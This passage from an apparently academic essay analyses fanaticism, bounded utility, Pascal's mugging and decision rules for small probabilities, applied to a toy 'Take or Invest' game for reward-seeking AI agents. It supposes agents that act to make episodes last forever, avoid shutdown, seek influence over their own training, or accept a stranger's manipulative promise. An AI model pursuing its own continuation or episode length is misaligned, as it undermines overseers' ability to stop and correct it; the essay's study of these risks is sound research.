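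Cramér's square root gives the game a value of about 3 coins in his version, but the problem returns if the prizes grow faster. With prizes of $4, $16, $64 and so on, the square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits the mathematician Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that only a bounded utility function gives the game a finite price for every possible series of prizes.

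The standard axioms of expected utility theory also require a ceiling on utility if they cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Under one of them, continuity, a player who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer B for certain to some gamble with a small chance of A and C otherwise. Let A be the St. Petersburg game, B ten dollars and C nothing. If the game has infinite value, so does a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it, and no chance is small enough to make the ten dollars better. If the axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, they don't require a ceiling. A forum essay, *Utility need not be bounded*, revises Leonard Savage's well-known axioms so that they permit unbounded utility.

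The researcher Paul Christiano gives a shorter argument in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022). Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1 point, a 1/8 chance of 3 points, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. Suppose each outcome, including nothing, is then replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement, since half of 1 is more than 0, half of 3 is more than 1, and half of 9 is more than 3. But the combined probabilities are the same as in the original lottery, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

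Preferences like these can also cost an agent money. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) imagine Lin, who values money without limit and holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game, and she pays $50 for the journey. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so she was certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home. Russell and Isaacs defend the requirement that every gamble should be worth as much as some possible outcome. This allows infinite utilities, so they don't conclude that utility must be bounded.

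All these arguments require infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that rules out episodes above a million steps has only finitely many lengths to consider, and Invest can't earn more than 100,000 points. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) gives the same reply for money, arguing that if wealth is bounded, its utility doesn't need to be. But the threshold at a million steps is only 0.009%, so an agent can avoid every St. Petersburg paradox and still prepare for an episode it considers extremely unlikely.

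The arguments also don't establish how low a ceiling should be. If no prize could be worth more than $2²⁴, about $17 million, the St. Petersburg game would have an expected value of just $25, and doubling the cap would add only one dollar. The same ceiling in points would be too high to change the agent's choice, because Invest would still be worth about 2,000 points under the T^(−1.5) prior, far more than Take.

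A lower ceiling would change that choice, but it would also make the agent indifferent to real gains. If each point were a patient cured, an agent with a hard cap of 100 would value curing 1,000 patients no more than curing 100. The smooth ceiling reduces this indifference but doesn't eliminate it. With α at 0.01, going from 1,000 patients to 10,000 adds less than 0.005% of the maximum utility, so the agent would refuse the larger number if it came with an extra one-in-20,000 risk of curing nobody. Kosonen considers such results troubling in ethics, where an additional happy life doesn't seem to matter less because many already exist. The objection is weaker for an AI that wants only its own reward, since its developers may be glad if it doesn't care about very large amounts.

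### A conjecture about clipping

Ordinary training might unintentionally push some models towards bounded utility, because many developers limit how far a single update can change a model. Markowitz and Staley (2023) describe how Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, clips the quantity it optimizes so that it can safely take several steps on the same batch of experience. In a note to *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen puts the usual limit at around 20% per step. An action that a model takes 10% of the time could then rise to only about 12% in one step, however high its return.

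Beyond some point, a higher return therefore brings no more reinforcement. Mallen reasons that a model that valued returns in proportion to their size would sometimes give up likely, moderate returns for a small chance of an enormous one, and that training would reinforce it less than a model that didn't. He thinks training could quite plausibly produce a model that maximizes the expected value of u(return), where u is bounded. If u stopped rising at 20 points, for example, the threshold in Take or Invest could never fall below 9/19, or about 47%.

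This is a conjecture, and Mallen reports no experiment that tests it. He also suggests that clipping might instead favor a model that seeks influence over its own future behavior, which would be less reassuring. Even if he is right about u, we could infer little from clipping about its upper limit. A model that had only received returns between 0 and 1 might never have reached that limit, and training would then have given it no reason to value 1,000 points at less than 1,000 times the value of one point.

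## The objection that the argument is fanatical

In Take or Invest, a 2% chance that the episode will last 10,000 steps is enough to determine the agent's choice. If utility has no upper limit, the same calculation implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance is also enough, provided the long episode would last more than about 90 trillion steps, or nearly three million years at one step per second. Someone who accepts the first result may well find the second absurd and begin to doubt the reasoning behind both.

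Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, however large a certain good is and however small a probability above zero is, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the certain good.

### Pascal's mugging with a longer episode

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks the chance of that might be one in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely.

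The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that he has these powers and would use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. Because this probability now applies to promises of every size, the mugger can hear it first and then make a large enough promise. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal, whose utility has no upper limit, hands over the wallet.

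A stranger could make a similar offer to the agent in Take or Invest. Suppose that before choosing, the agent receives a message from someone who claims to control the timer and promises an episode of 1,000 quadrillion steps. At one step per second, that would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The agent thinks the promise has one chance in 10 quadrillion of being true and otherwise expects ten steps. Invest then has an expected value of 11 points, 1 from the likely short episode and 10 from the unlikely long one, so the agent chooses it over Take, which is worth 10. If the agent thought the promise was ten times less likely to be true, the stranger could make up for that by promising an episode ten times as long.

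Every quantity in the example is finite, so the problem doesn't come from infinity. The problem requires the probability to stay fixed as the promised payoff grows, and a prior that penalizes large stakes would prevent that. The problem can also arise without magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds another dialogue on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it.

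### Where ordinary prudence ends

Acting on an unlikely possibility is often sensible. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the example of Kayla, who has a cough that is very probably from an allergy, with a small chance that it is COVID-19. She skips her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. She is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but few people would call her a fanatic. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) points out that it is hard to find a principle that rules out mainstream projects to protect the distant future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

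Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's work gives an example of each mistake. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party tomorrow because you might win the lottery.

One way to judge whether a gamble is prudent or fanatical is by how many attempts it would need before it was likely to succeed, though no single probability separates the two. If each episode has a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 steps, then after 35 episodes an agent that always invests will probably be ahead of one that always takes. If the chance is one in a trillion, the agent would need about 700 billion episodes to have an even chance of a single long one.

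The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should ignore very small chances because they live only once and make too few decisions for their luck to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and that if enough of them make fanatical choices, some of those choices will eventually succeed. The same reasoning applies to developers who run a model in millions of episodes, at least for probabilities of one in 100,000 or so. But an agent that cares only about its own episode is in the situation Monton describes, because it gets only one attempt.

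The source of the probability matters too. If an agent knows that 2,000 of the last 100,000 episodes were long, it has good evidence for its 2% estimate. Pascal has no such record of muggers with magical powers, and gives them some probability only because he can't rule them out.

By either standard, many questions about episode length involve ordinary probabilities. The thresholds for episodes of 1,000 and 10,000 steps were 9.1% and 0.9%, and people routinely insure against smaller risks. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, one turn in a thousand lasted at least 60 times as long as the median.

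Refuting fanaticism would not settle these cases. Fanaticism is false if there is even one certain good and one probability so small that no prize offered at that probability could make up for losing the good. An agent could reject fanaticism by ignoring everything less likely than one in a million and still choose Invest at 2%.

### A chain of good trades

It is easy to refuse the mugger but harder to find a general rule for refusing. Beckstead and Thomas show why with a story in which the devil offers a dying person a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the extra years of life on offer by ten and slightly lowers the chance of getting them. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years, and dies that night.

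A similar chain can begin with an agent that has already invested and is certain its episode will last 100 steps, which is worth 10 points. Each trade makes the episode ten times longer but multiplies the probability of getting it by 0.99. If the gamble fails, the episode ends at once and the agent gets no points.

| Trades accepted | Chance of getting the episode | Length if it happens |
|---|---|---|
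| 0 | 100% | 100 steps |
| 1 | 99% | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 98% | 10,000 steps |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰² steps |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰² steps |

Each trade multiplies the agent's expected total by 9.9, so it looks attractive by itself. But after 1,000 trades, the agent has exchanged a certain 10 points for a probability of about 0.00004 of getting a far larger total, and further trades can make that probability arbitrarily small.

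Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features: it is reckless, it is timid, or it violates transitivity. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, and a reckless agent accepts the whole chain. A timid agent can at some point refuse to give up a tiny amount of probability, however much longer the next episode would be. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

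A utility ceiling makes an agent timid. An agent that places no value on points above 100 accepts the first trade, which gives it a 99% chance of 100 points, but refuses the second, which would lower that chance to 98% in exchange for points it doesn't value. An agent whose utility is roughly the logarithm of its total also stops, after about 100 trades. This agent isn't timid, though. Its utility has no ceiling, so it would keep trading if the lengths grew fast enough.

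Timidity has odd results even when no probability is small. Suppose a coin toss will give someone either 10¹⁰ years of happy life or an hour of misery. They can swap it for a toss that gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, timidity implies that the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and that they should refuse the swap.

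An agent that gives up transitivity can approve of every trade without approving of the chain as a whole. But if it actually prefers the certain 100 steps to the final gamble and is offered all the options at once, then whichever one it picks, it will prefer another.

An agent may also be unsure whether its utility should have a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it treats this like any other uncertainty, even a little doubt about the ceiling makes it reckless. Suppose it is 99% sure that points above 100 are worthless, but gives a 1% probability to the view that every point counts in full. If it weights the two views by their probabilities, each point above 100 is worth 0.01, so its utility has no ceiling. With a firm ceiling of 100, the threshold for Invest could never fall below 9.1%. With the 1% doubt, the threshold falls to 0.9% when the long episode would last about 900,000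 steps, and keeps falling for longer episodes. The agent could avoid this by acting only on the view it considers most likely, as some philosophers recommend in ethics.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism in ethics, because every way of avoiding it is worse. In one of his arguments, he claims that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every outcome in both is worth ten times as much.

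An agent with a ceiling of 100 points violates this principle. Given a 10% chance of 10,000 steps, it values Invest at 10.9 points and chooses it over Take. If every payment becomes ten times larger, Take reaches the ceiling immediately and Invest is worth only 19 points, so the agent switches to Take. Another non-fanatical agent could respect the principle, but only if there is some small probability at which it would not give up even the smallest certain good for a prize of any size. Wilkinson shows that there must then be two almost equal probabilities such that the agent never prefers a prize at the lower probability, however large, to a prize at the higher one, however small.

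The argument is less persuasive for an AI that wants reward. Wilkinson accepts that a person's hundredth dollar can be worth less than the first, and denies only that moral value can diminish in this way. An AI might value each additional point of reward less than the one before, as people often do with dollars.

He also argues that a ceiling on the total value of the world would make irrelevant facts matter. Whether we should help someone today surely doesn't depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, but with a ceiling, a happy enough past could leave almost no room for improvement. The agent with a ceiling was affected by its past in the same way when 50 points from earlier raised its threshold from 9.1% to 18%. This is less strange in an agent that wants only reward, since people also want less food after a meal.

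Some ceilings, such as Forethought's exponential formula, avoid this. Russell uses a formula of the same type to show that a theory can avoid fanaticism about gains while ignoring the distant past. But he also shows that if outcomes can be bad as well as good, the theory becomes fanatical about losses, because the formula has no lower limit.

This could matter in practice. Suppose an agent uses the exponential formula with α at 0.01 and can lose 0.1 point per step. If it lost that much at every step of a 30,000-step episode, it would lose 3,000 points. The agent would choose zero reward over any reward, however large, that came with a one-in-10-trillion chance of such an episode.

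A further argument, which Wilkinson considers the strongest, concerns facts that somebody could learn but hasn't. Suppose an agent has forgotten its score so far and must choose between 10 certain points and a 2% chance of an enormous prize. The certain points bring the agent up to a given total, such as 5,000, only if its old score was between 4,990 and 5,000, while the prize could do so from almost any lower score. If the agent is unsure enough about its old score, the gamble gives it at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some.

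The gamble then seems undeniably better, by a principle called stochastic dominance that few decision theorists reject. So an agent that doesn't know its score should gamble. But if the agent isn't fanatical about this gamble and ignores points it already has, it would choose the certain 10 points once it learned its score, whatever the score was. It therefore gambles knowing that it would change its mind. In Wilkinson's version, the unknown is how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and a historian could spend years on research only to reach a conclusion that was predictable from the start.

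How uncertain the agent must be depends on the gamble. Wilkinson uses a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Half of its probability lies within some distance of the center, and that distance must be at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the prize. For a sure gain of 10 points, that is 500 points if the chance of the prize is 2%, and 10 trillion points if it is one in a trillion. Someone who cares about all the good and bad in the universe might be that uncertain, but an AI that cares only about its reward in one episode would almost never be, especially since the distribution also includes enormous negative scores. The argument therefore gives such an AI little reason to be fanatical.

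### Russell's replies

Russell's main reply is that the general principles behind these arguments count against fanaticism as well. One of these principles is that two equally good gambles should remain equally good after we add the same unaffected events to both. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a short version of the problem. Game A is a St. Petersburg game played only if a coin lands heads, and game B is the same game played only if the coin lands tails. Whichever game isn't played pays nothing, so the two are equally good.

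Now suppose that in a distant galaxy, the outcome always matches that of game A. The combined totals have these probabilities:

| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A here and A far away | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| B here and A far away | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The columns continue in the same way. The second row is better, because it has a 2 where the first has a 0 and the rows are otherwise the same. So the choice between A and B depends on another galaxy after all. Anyone who accepts fanaticism and stochastic dominance has to admit that distant events can matter, which was supposed to be the embarrassing result of rejecting fanaticism.

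The argument about what somebody could learn has a similar problem. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Lin's ticket and a stranger's are equally good beforehand, but Lin would prefer her own once she learned what the stranger's had won, whatever the amount. She therefore knows what she would conclude after learning more, but can't conclude it in advance. Fanaticism leads to the same kind of inconsistency that Wilkinson uses against its critics.

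Weaker versions of the principles do support fanaticism. One version, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, is enough to prove that if distant events can be irrelevant, then fanaticism is true. Russell doubts that we should trust this version, because the natural reason for believing it also supports the general version, which is false if more happy lives are always better.

Wilkinson agrees that the general version fails. He proposes that unaffected events should make no difference when they are statistically independent of the choice, as events in ancient Egypt normally are. This avoids the counterexample, in which the distant outcome depends on the same coin as the choice. But he acknowledges that the new principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost every verdict of expected value theory. Someone who accepts both can't prefer a certain 10 points to a 50%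 chance of 21. Many people who aren't tempted by fanaticism would consider that preference reasonable, so they have grounds to reject the new principle even in cases without tiny probabilities.

Russell also describes how an agent could ignore distant events without being fanatical, by capping the value of each region of the world separately and adding up the results. The corresponding rule for an AI would cap its score separately in each episode. What happened in one episode would then never affect its choice in another, but great success in one might not make up for a large loss in another. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent position is very strange.

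### Episodes that never end

Every episode considered so far has been finite, even when the average length was infinite. An agent might also give some probability to an episode that never ends, in which Invest would earn infinitely many points. The expected value of Invest is then infinite whether that probability is 2% or one in a trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless agent is likely to end up in this position, which they call infinity obsession. Such an agent already prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast finite reward to a certain 10 points. An infinite reward would be better still, so the agent must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that to the 10 points.

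Infinite values also prevent some obvious comparisons. An investment that pays 0.2 points per step is better than one that pays 0.1, but if the episode might never end, both have infinite expected value. The same is true of a plan with a 2% chance of an endless episode and a plan with a 1% chance.

An agent could deal with this by comparing how many points it expects each plan to have earned by step N, and choosing the plan that stays ahead once N is large enough. This gives the right answer in both examples, but it doesn't make the agent less fanatical. Invest overtakes Take after about 4,500 steps if the chance of an endless episode is 2%, and after about 90 trillion steps if the chance is one in a trillion, so the agent chooses Invest in both cases.

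Beckstead and Thomas show that, under slightly stronger assumptions, a reckless agent will value any increase in the chance of an infinite reward above every finite consideration. They imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a finite utopia, but they spend almost all their resources looking for infinite value and never find it. An AI that reasoned like this might put all its effort into making its episode last forever.

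The agent's behavior might not look unusual at first, because avoiding shutdown helps with a long finite episode as well as an endless one. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about humanity, arguing that a flourishing civilization would have the best chance of achieving either finite or infinite value. But they find the change in reasons disturbing. The main reason not to smoke would be to improve your chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer itself would hardly matter.

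Two common features of AI training would prevent the problem. With a discount factor of 0.999, Invest is worth only 100 points even if it yields points forever. And if a language model receives a single reward at the end of its episode, it would receive no reward in an endless one. But even with these features, the possibility of a long, finite episode can still determine what the agent does, however unlikely that episode is.

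### What an agent should do and what it will do

The charge of fanaticism can support either the norm that a rational agent shouldn't let such remote possibilities decide its actions or the prediction that the AI systems people build won't. An argument for the norm doesn't establish the prediction, because an AI does what its design and training lead it to do, whether or not that is rational.

Suppose a planning program multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If it gives the stranger's promise one chance in 10 quadrillion, it will choose Invest. Its developers may think this ridiculous, but the program has no separate check that would reject a ridiculous answer. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that he might have a solution if he could formalize the internal criterion that told him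 he didn't want this result.

People often depart from norms about small probabilities too. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He uses these findings to argue that we should put little trust in our intuitions about unlikely events. They also show that a norm can be a poor guide to how people behave, since hardly anyone thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe should be ignored.

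Conversely, even if Wilkinson is right that fanaticism is true, a trained neural network won't necessarily be fanatical.

The rewards in training are a better basis for a prediction. Suppose a model goes through 10,000 training episodes, each with a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 steps. About 200 of them will be long, and Invest will earn about twice as much on average as Take. Training that reinforces high reward should therefore favor Invest. If the chance of a long episode is one in a trillion, the model will almost certainly never experience one. Invest will earn 1 point every time and Take will earn 10, so training should favor Take, however valuable a long episode would have been. The model could therefore learn to prepare for ordinary risks but ignore the extremely unlikely ones that prompt the charge of fanaticism, even if nobody intended this.

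But training can discourage fanatical choices only in situations that it includes. A model that has learned to multiply probabilities by rewards might apply the same method to a stranger's promise, even if it never saw one in training. If developers included many false promises, the model would lose reward whenever it believed them, and would probably learn to ignore them. It might still act on a remote possibility that it thought of itself.

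Developers who hope that an AI will refuse fanatical gambles therefore need evidence about that particular AI, such as how it responds when the promised reward grows but the evidence for the reward doesn't. A convincing argument that fanaticism is irrational would give them a reason to build an AI that refuses these gambles, but they would still have to find a decision rule that rejects them without ignoring a 2% chance.

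## Decision rules that set remote possibilities aside

Philosophers who reject fanaticism have proposed several replacements for expected value. Take or Invest is a useful test of these rules when the episode has a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 steps and a 98% chance of lasting ten, because the long episode is unlikely but not absurdly so. Invest has an expected value of about 21 points, and Take is worth 10. An agent that follows one of the new rules might refuse Pascal's mugger and still choose Invest, or it might refuse both gambles.

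### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that we should do this however large the possible prize. The philosopher Nicholas Smith had argued in 2014 that doing so is permissible but not required.

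Kosonen lists some suggested cutoffs. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Monton's cutoff is about one in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row. Both are far below 2%, so an agent that adopted either would still choose Invest. It would choose Take only if its cutoff were above 2%.

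But this assumes that every long episode has the same length. Suppose a long episode could last anywhere from 5,001 to 15,000 steps, with each length equally likely. The expected value of Invest is still about 21 points, but each of these lengths has a probability of one in 500,000. An agent with a 1% cutoff that judges each length separately will ignore all of them and choose Take. With the same beliefs and cutoff, an agent that judges the probability of the episode lasting at least 1,000 steps will choose Invest, because that probability is 2%.

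Kosonen considers a natural rule that treats two outcomes as separate only if the agent prefers one to the other. In this example, the rule divides outcomes as finely as possible, because an agent that has invested gets another 0.1 point for every extra step. If developers instead gave a flat 1,000 points for investing in any long episode, all 10,000 lengths would count as one outcome with a 2% chance. The agent would then switch from Take to Invest, even though the expected reward would hardly change.

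A rule that ignores improbable outcomes can end up ignoring every possible outcome. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payment has a tiny probability, so a player who ignores tiny probabilities has nothing left to consider. An agent with a 1% cutoff has the same problem if it considers every episode length from 1 to 1,000 equally likely. It could lower its cutoff until some outcomes are likely enough to consider, but as Kosonen points out, this fails when outcomes vary continuously and each has a probability of zero.

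Kosonen also shows that a cutoff can make an agent prefer an option that never turns out better than the alternative. A random number from 1 to 100 determines the prize:

| Number drawn | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | nothing | nothing |

Option B is at least as good as option A whatever the number is, and better if it is 50. But an agent with a 3% cutoff ignores the $100 prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Option A then has a 50/99 chance of $10 and is worth $5.05, while option B has a 49/98 chance and is worth $5.00, so the agent chooses A.

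### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids these problems, though they don't endorse it. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts a fixed amount of probability from each end, and averages the rest. It considers the discarded ends only to break ties.

With a cut of 1% at each end, half of the 2% chance of 10,000 steps survives, and Invest is worth

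$$\frac{0.97\times 1+0.01\times 1{,}000}{0.98}\approx 11.2$$

so the agent chooses it. If the long episode could last anywhere from 5,001 to 15,000 steps, the cut removes the longer half of these lengths. The value of Invest falls to about 8.6 points, and the agent chooses Take. The result still depends on how the 2% is spread, but no longer on how anyone describes it, because grouping lengths together doesn't change which totals belong to the best 1%. The agent that considers every length from 1 to 1,000 equally likely now has no difficulty either. It ignores the ten shortest and the ten longest, and values Invest at about 50 points.

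An agent that cuts off the tails of its distribution of outcomes ignores a long episode with a probability below 1%, however long it would be. But Kosonen notes that the agent might still pay Pascal's mugger if it already sees a 2% chance of an equally enormous reward from another source, because rewards of that size are then no longer in the tail and the mugger's offer counts. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the cutoff vary with the context doesn't help.

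### Small risks in a series of choices

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities causes trouble over a series of choices. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1% would accept a 0.5% risk of losing everything in return for 0.1 point. If it did so 200 times, it would have about a 63% chance of losing everything. Smith and Monton reply that an agent should judge similar choices together. It would then see that the combined risk is far above 1%.

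This reply doesn't cover an example of Kosonen's in which the choices are not similar. Suppose an agent cuts 1% from each end. It has a 98% chance of receiving 1 point. In the other 2% of cases, it must choose between getting nothing and tossing a coin that wins it 1 point or loses it a million. If it reaches that choice, it will refuse to toss the coin, because a 50% chance of losing a million points is too large to cut.

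But before it knows whether it will face the choice, the agent prefers a plan to toss the coin. The plan raises its chance of getting the point from 98% to 99%, and the agent ignores the 1% chance of the loss because it is so small. Since it can foresee that it won't carry out the plan, it will pay a small fee, such as 0.005 point, to anyone who can force it to. It could have followed the same plan without paying, so it ends up 0.005 point worse off than necessary, whatever happens. Decision theorists call this kind of trap a money pump.

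The agent could avoid the fee by always keeping to its plans. But it would have to risk a million points on a coin toss to win one point, even after learning that it faced that choice. Kosonen considers this unreasonable, and concludes that the money pump seriously undermines every version of the idea that remote possibilities can be set aside.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

An agent can also consider every possibility but give extra weight to the bad ones. In risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. It multiplies each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Invest yields at least 1 point and has a 2% chance of yielding 999 more, so its value is

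$$1+r(0.02)\times 999$$

If r(p) is p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², the 2% chance counts as only 0.04%, so Invest is worth about 1.4 points and the agent chooses Take. Squaring values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, so Invest scores well only if the episode is long both times.

The threshold probability for 10,000 steps rises from 0.9% to 9.5%, since the square of the long episode's probability now has to exceed the old threshold. But the new threshold still approaches zero as the long episode gets longer. When the long episode has a 2% probability, the agent switches to Invest if that episode would last more than about 225,000 steps. When the probability is one in a trillion, it switches at about 9 × 10²⁵ steps, compared with 90 trillion for an agent that maximizes expected value. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, this kind of risk aversion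 can't prevent fanaticism unless utility has a ceiling.

An agent that weights risks in this way gives up a principle called independence. If it prefers one option to another, independence requires it to keep that preference when the choice is only one part of a larger gamble and the other part is the same either way. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether the agent receives 10,000 points outright or faces Take or Invest. If it loses the toss, it will choose Take, because it values Take at 10 points and Invest at 1.4. Before the toss, however, it values a plan to choose Take at 2,507.5 points and a plan to choose Invest at about 2,510.8:

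$$10+0.5^2\times 9{,}990=2{,}507.5$$

$$1+0.51^2\times 999+0.5^2\times 9{,}000\approx 2{,}510.8$$

The 1,000 points from a long episode are now in the middle of the possible results, so they count for more than when they were the best result. The agent would therefore give up as many as 3 points before the toss to force itself to invest, and would end up worse off than if it had followed that plan without giving up any points. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses traps like this to defend independence as a requirement of rationality.

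Like the agent with square-root utility, such an agent always chooses Take if it judges 1,000 episodes one at a time, and so earns less than half of what investing would bring on average. If it considered the episodes together, it would invest, because even with squared weights it would value the whole series of investments at about 18,500 points, compared with 10,000 for always choosing Take. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao applies similar reasoning to moral decisions, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value across a long series of choices. The argument has less force for an AI that cares only about its current episode.

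### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every possible total and more likely to reach some. Wilkinson used stochastic dominance to argue for fanaticism. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, turns it into a complete decision rule, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

By this rule, the agent may choose either Take or Invest, because Take is certain to reach 10 points while Invest has only a 2% chance of doing so, but only Invest can reach 1,000, also with a 2% chance. On its own, the rule hardly restricts the agent, which may choose Take even when the long episode is 99.9% likely and Invest even when that probability is one in a trillion.

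Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes much stricter if the agent is very unsure about its background score, the part of its total that doesn't depend on the present choice. This could be an earlier score it has forgotten or, for an agent that cares about the whole world, the value of everything that happens elsewhere.

For any target total, choosing Invest rather than Take helps the agent reach the target if the episode is long and its background score is between 10 and 1,000 points short, a range of 990 points. It makes the agent miss the target if the episode is short and its background score is between 1 and 10 points short, a range of 9 points. If the agent's uncertainty is spread so widely that all these scores are about equally likely, Invest adds a chance of reaching the target proportional to 0.02 × 990, or 19.8, and removes a chance proportional to 0.98 × 9, or about 8.8.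 The gain is larger than the loss for every target, so Invest dominates Take and the agent must choose it. The difference between the two numbers, about 11, equals Invest's advantage in expected value.

Moderate uncertainty can make the rule agree closely with expected value. In Tarsney's example, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25%. If the person choosing is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of some central estimate, the gamble dominates doing nothing once the chance of saving the two lives exceeds about 25.2%.

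Take or Invest needs more uncertainty before the agent has to choose Invest, because its outcomes are further apart. With the same distribution measured in points, the agent must choose Invest if the probability of the long episode is above about 5.3%, so at 2% it may still choose either option. The 95% range would have to extend about 1,570 points to each side before Invest was required at 2%.

Remote possibilities need far more background uncertainty. A long episode can't raise the agent's chance of reaching any target by more than the probability that the episode happens, however long it would be. If that probability is one in a trillion, the 95% range would have to extend about 27 trillion points to each side. Tarsney therefore gets something like a cutoff for small probabilities, though it applies to whole sets of outcomes, so it doesn't matter how they are divided. The cutoff falls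 as background uncertainty grows, so someone who cares about everything in the universe could still have to accept some very long shots. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney goes further and argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

An AI that cares only about its reward may not have the kind of uncertainty needed for Invest to dominate Take. Its background score must be independent of how long the episode lasts, which rules out a steady 5 points per step. The probabilities of extreme scores must fall more slowly than those of a bell curve. The score must also be able to go below zero, because otherwise Take guarantees a total of at least 10 points and Invest doesn't. So if overseers never give negative rewards, Invest can't dominate Take, however unsure the agent is about what it has already earned.

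### Moderate cases and fanatical ones

The table compares the 2% chance of 10,000 steps with a stranger's promise of 10⁴⁰ steps, which the agent thinks has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being true. In both cases, the episode otherwise lasts ten steps.

| Rule | 2% chance of 10,000 steps | Stranger's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Invest | Invest |
| Ignore probabilities below one in 10,000 | Invest | Take |
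| Ignore probabilities below 5% | Take | Take |
| Cut 1% from each end | Invest | Take |
| Risk weighting with p² | Take | Invest |
| Stochastic dominance, background score known | Either | Either |
| Stochastic dominance, 95% range of 2,000 points each way | Invest | Either |

A low cutoff and a small cut at each end both stop the agent from taking the fanatical gamble on the stranger's promise. Stochastic dominance with moderate background uncertainty only makes that gamble optional. Under all three rules, the agent still prepares for a long episode that it considers only 2% likely, so they would do little to help developers who worry about that behavior. Risk weighting stops the agent from preparing in the 2% case but doesn't stop it from accepting the stranger's promise. Even under a much steeper weighting, the agent could still accept if the stranger promised a longer episode.

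Of the rules in the table, only the 5% cutoff makes the agent choose Take in both cases, but it would affect much more than episode length. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that agents who exclude unlikely states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk. An agent with a 5% cutoff would treat a command with a 4% chance of deleting a user's files the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance, and would run the riskier command if it saved a single step.

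## Agents designed not to respond to episode length

Developers could change only how an agent treats the length of its episode, rather than how it treats every small probability. Such a design could stop the agent from lengthening its episode, from preparing for a long one, or both.

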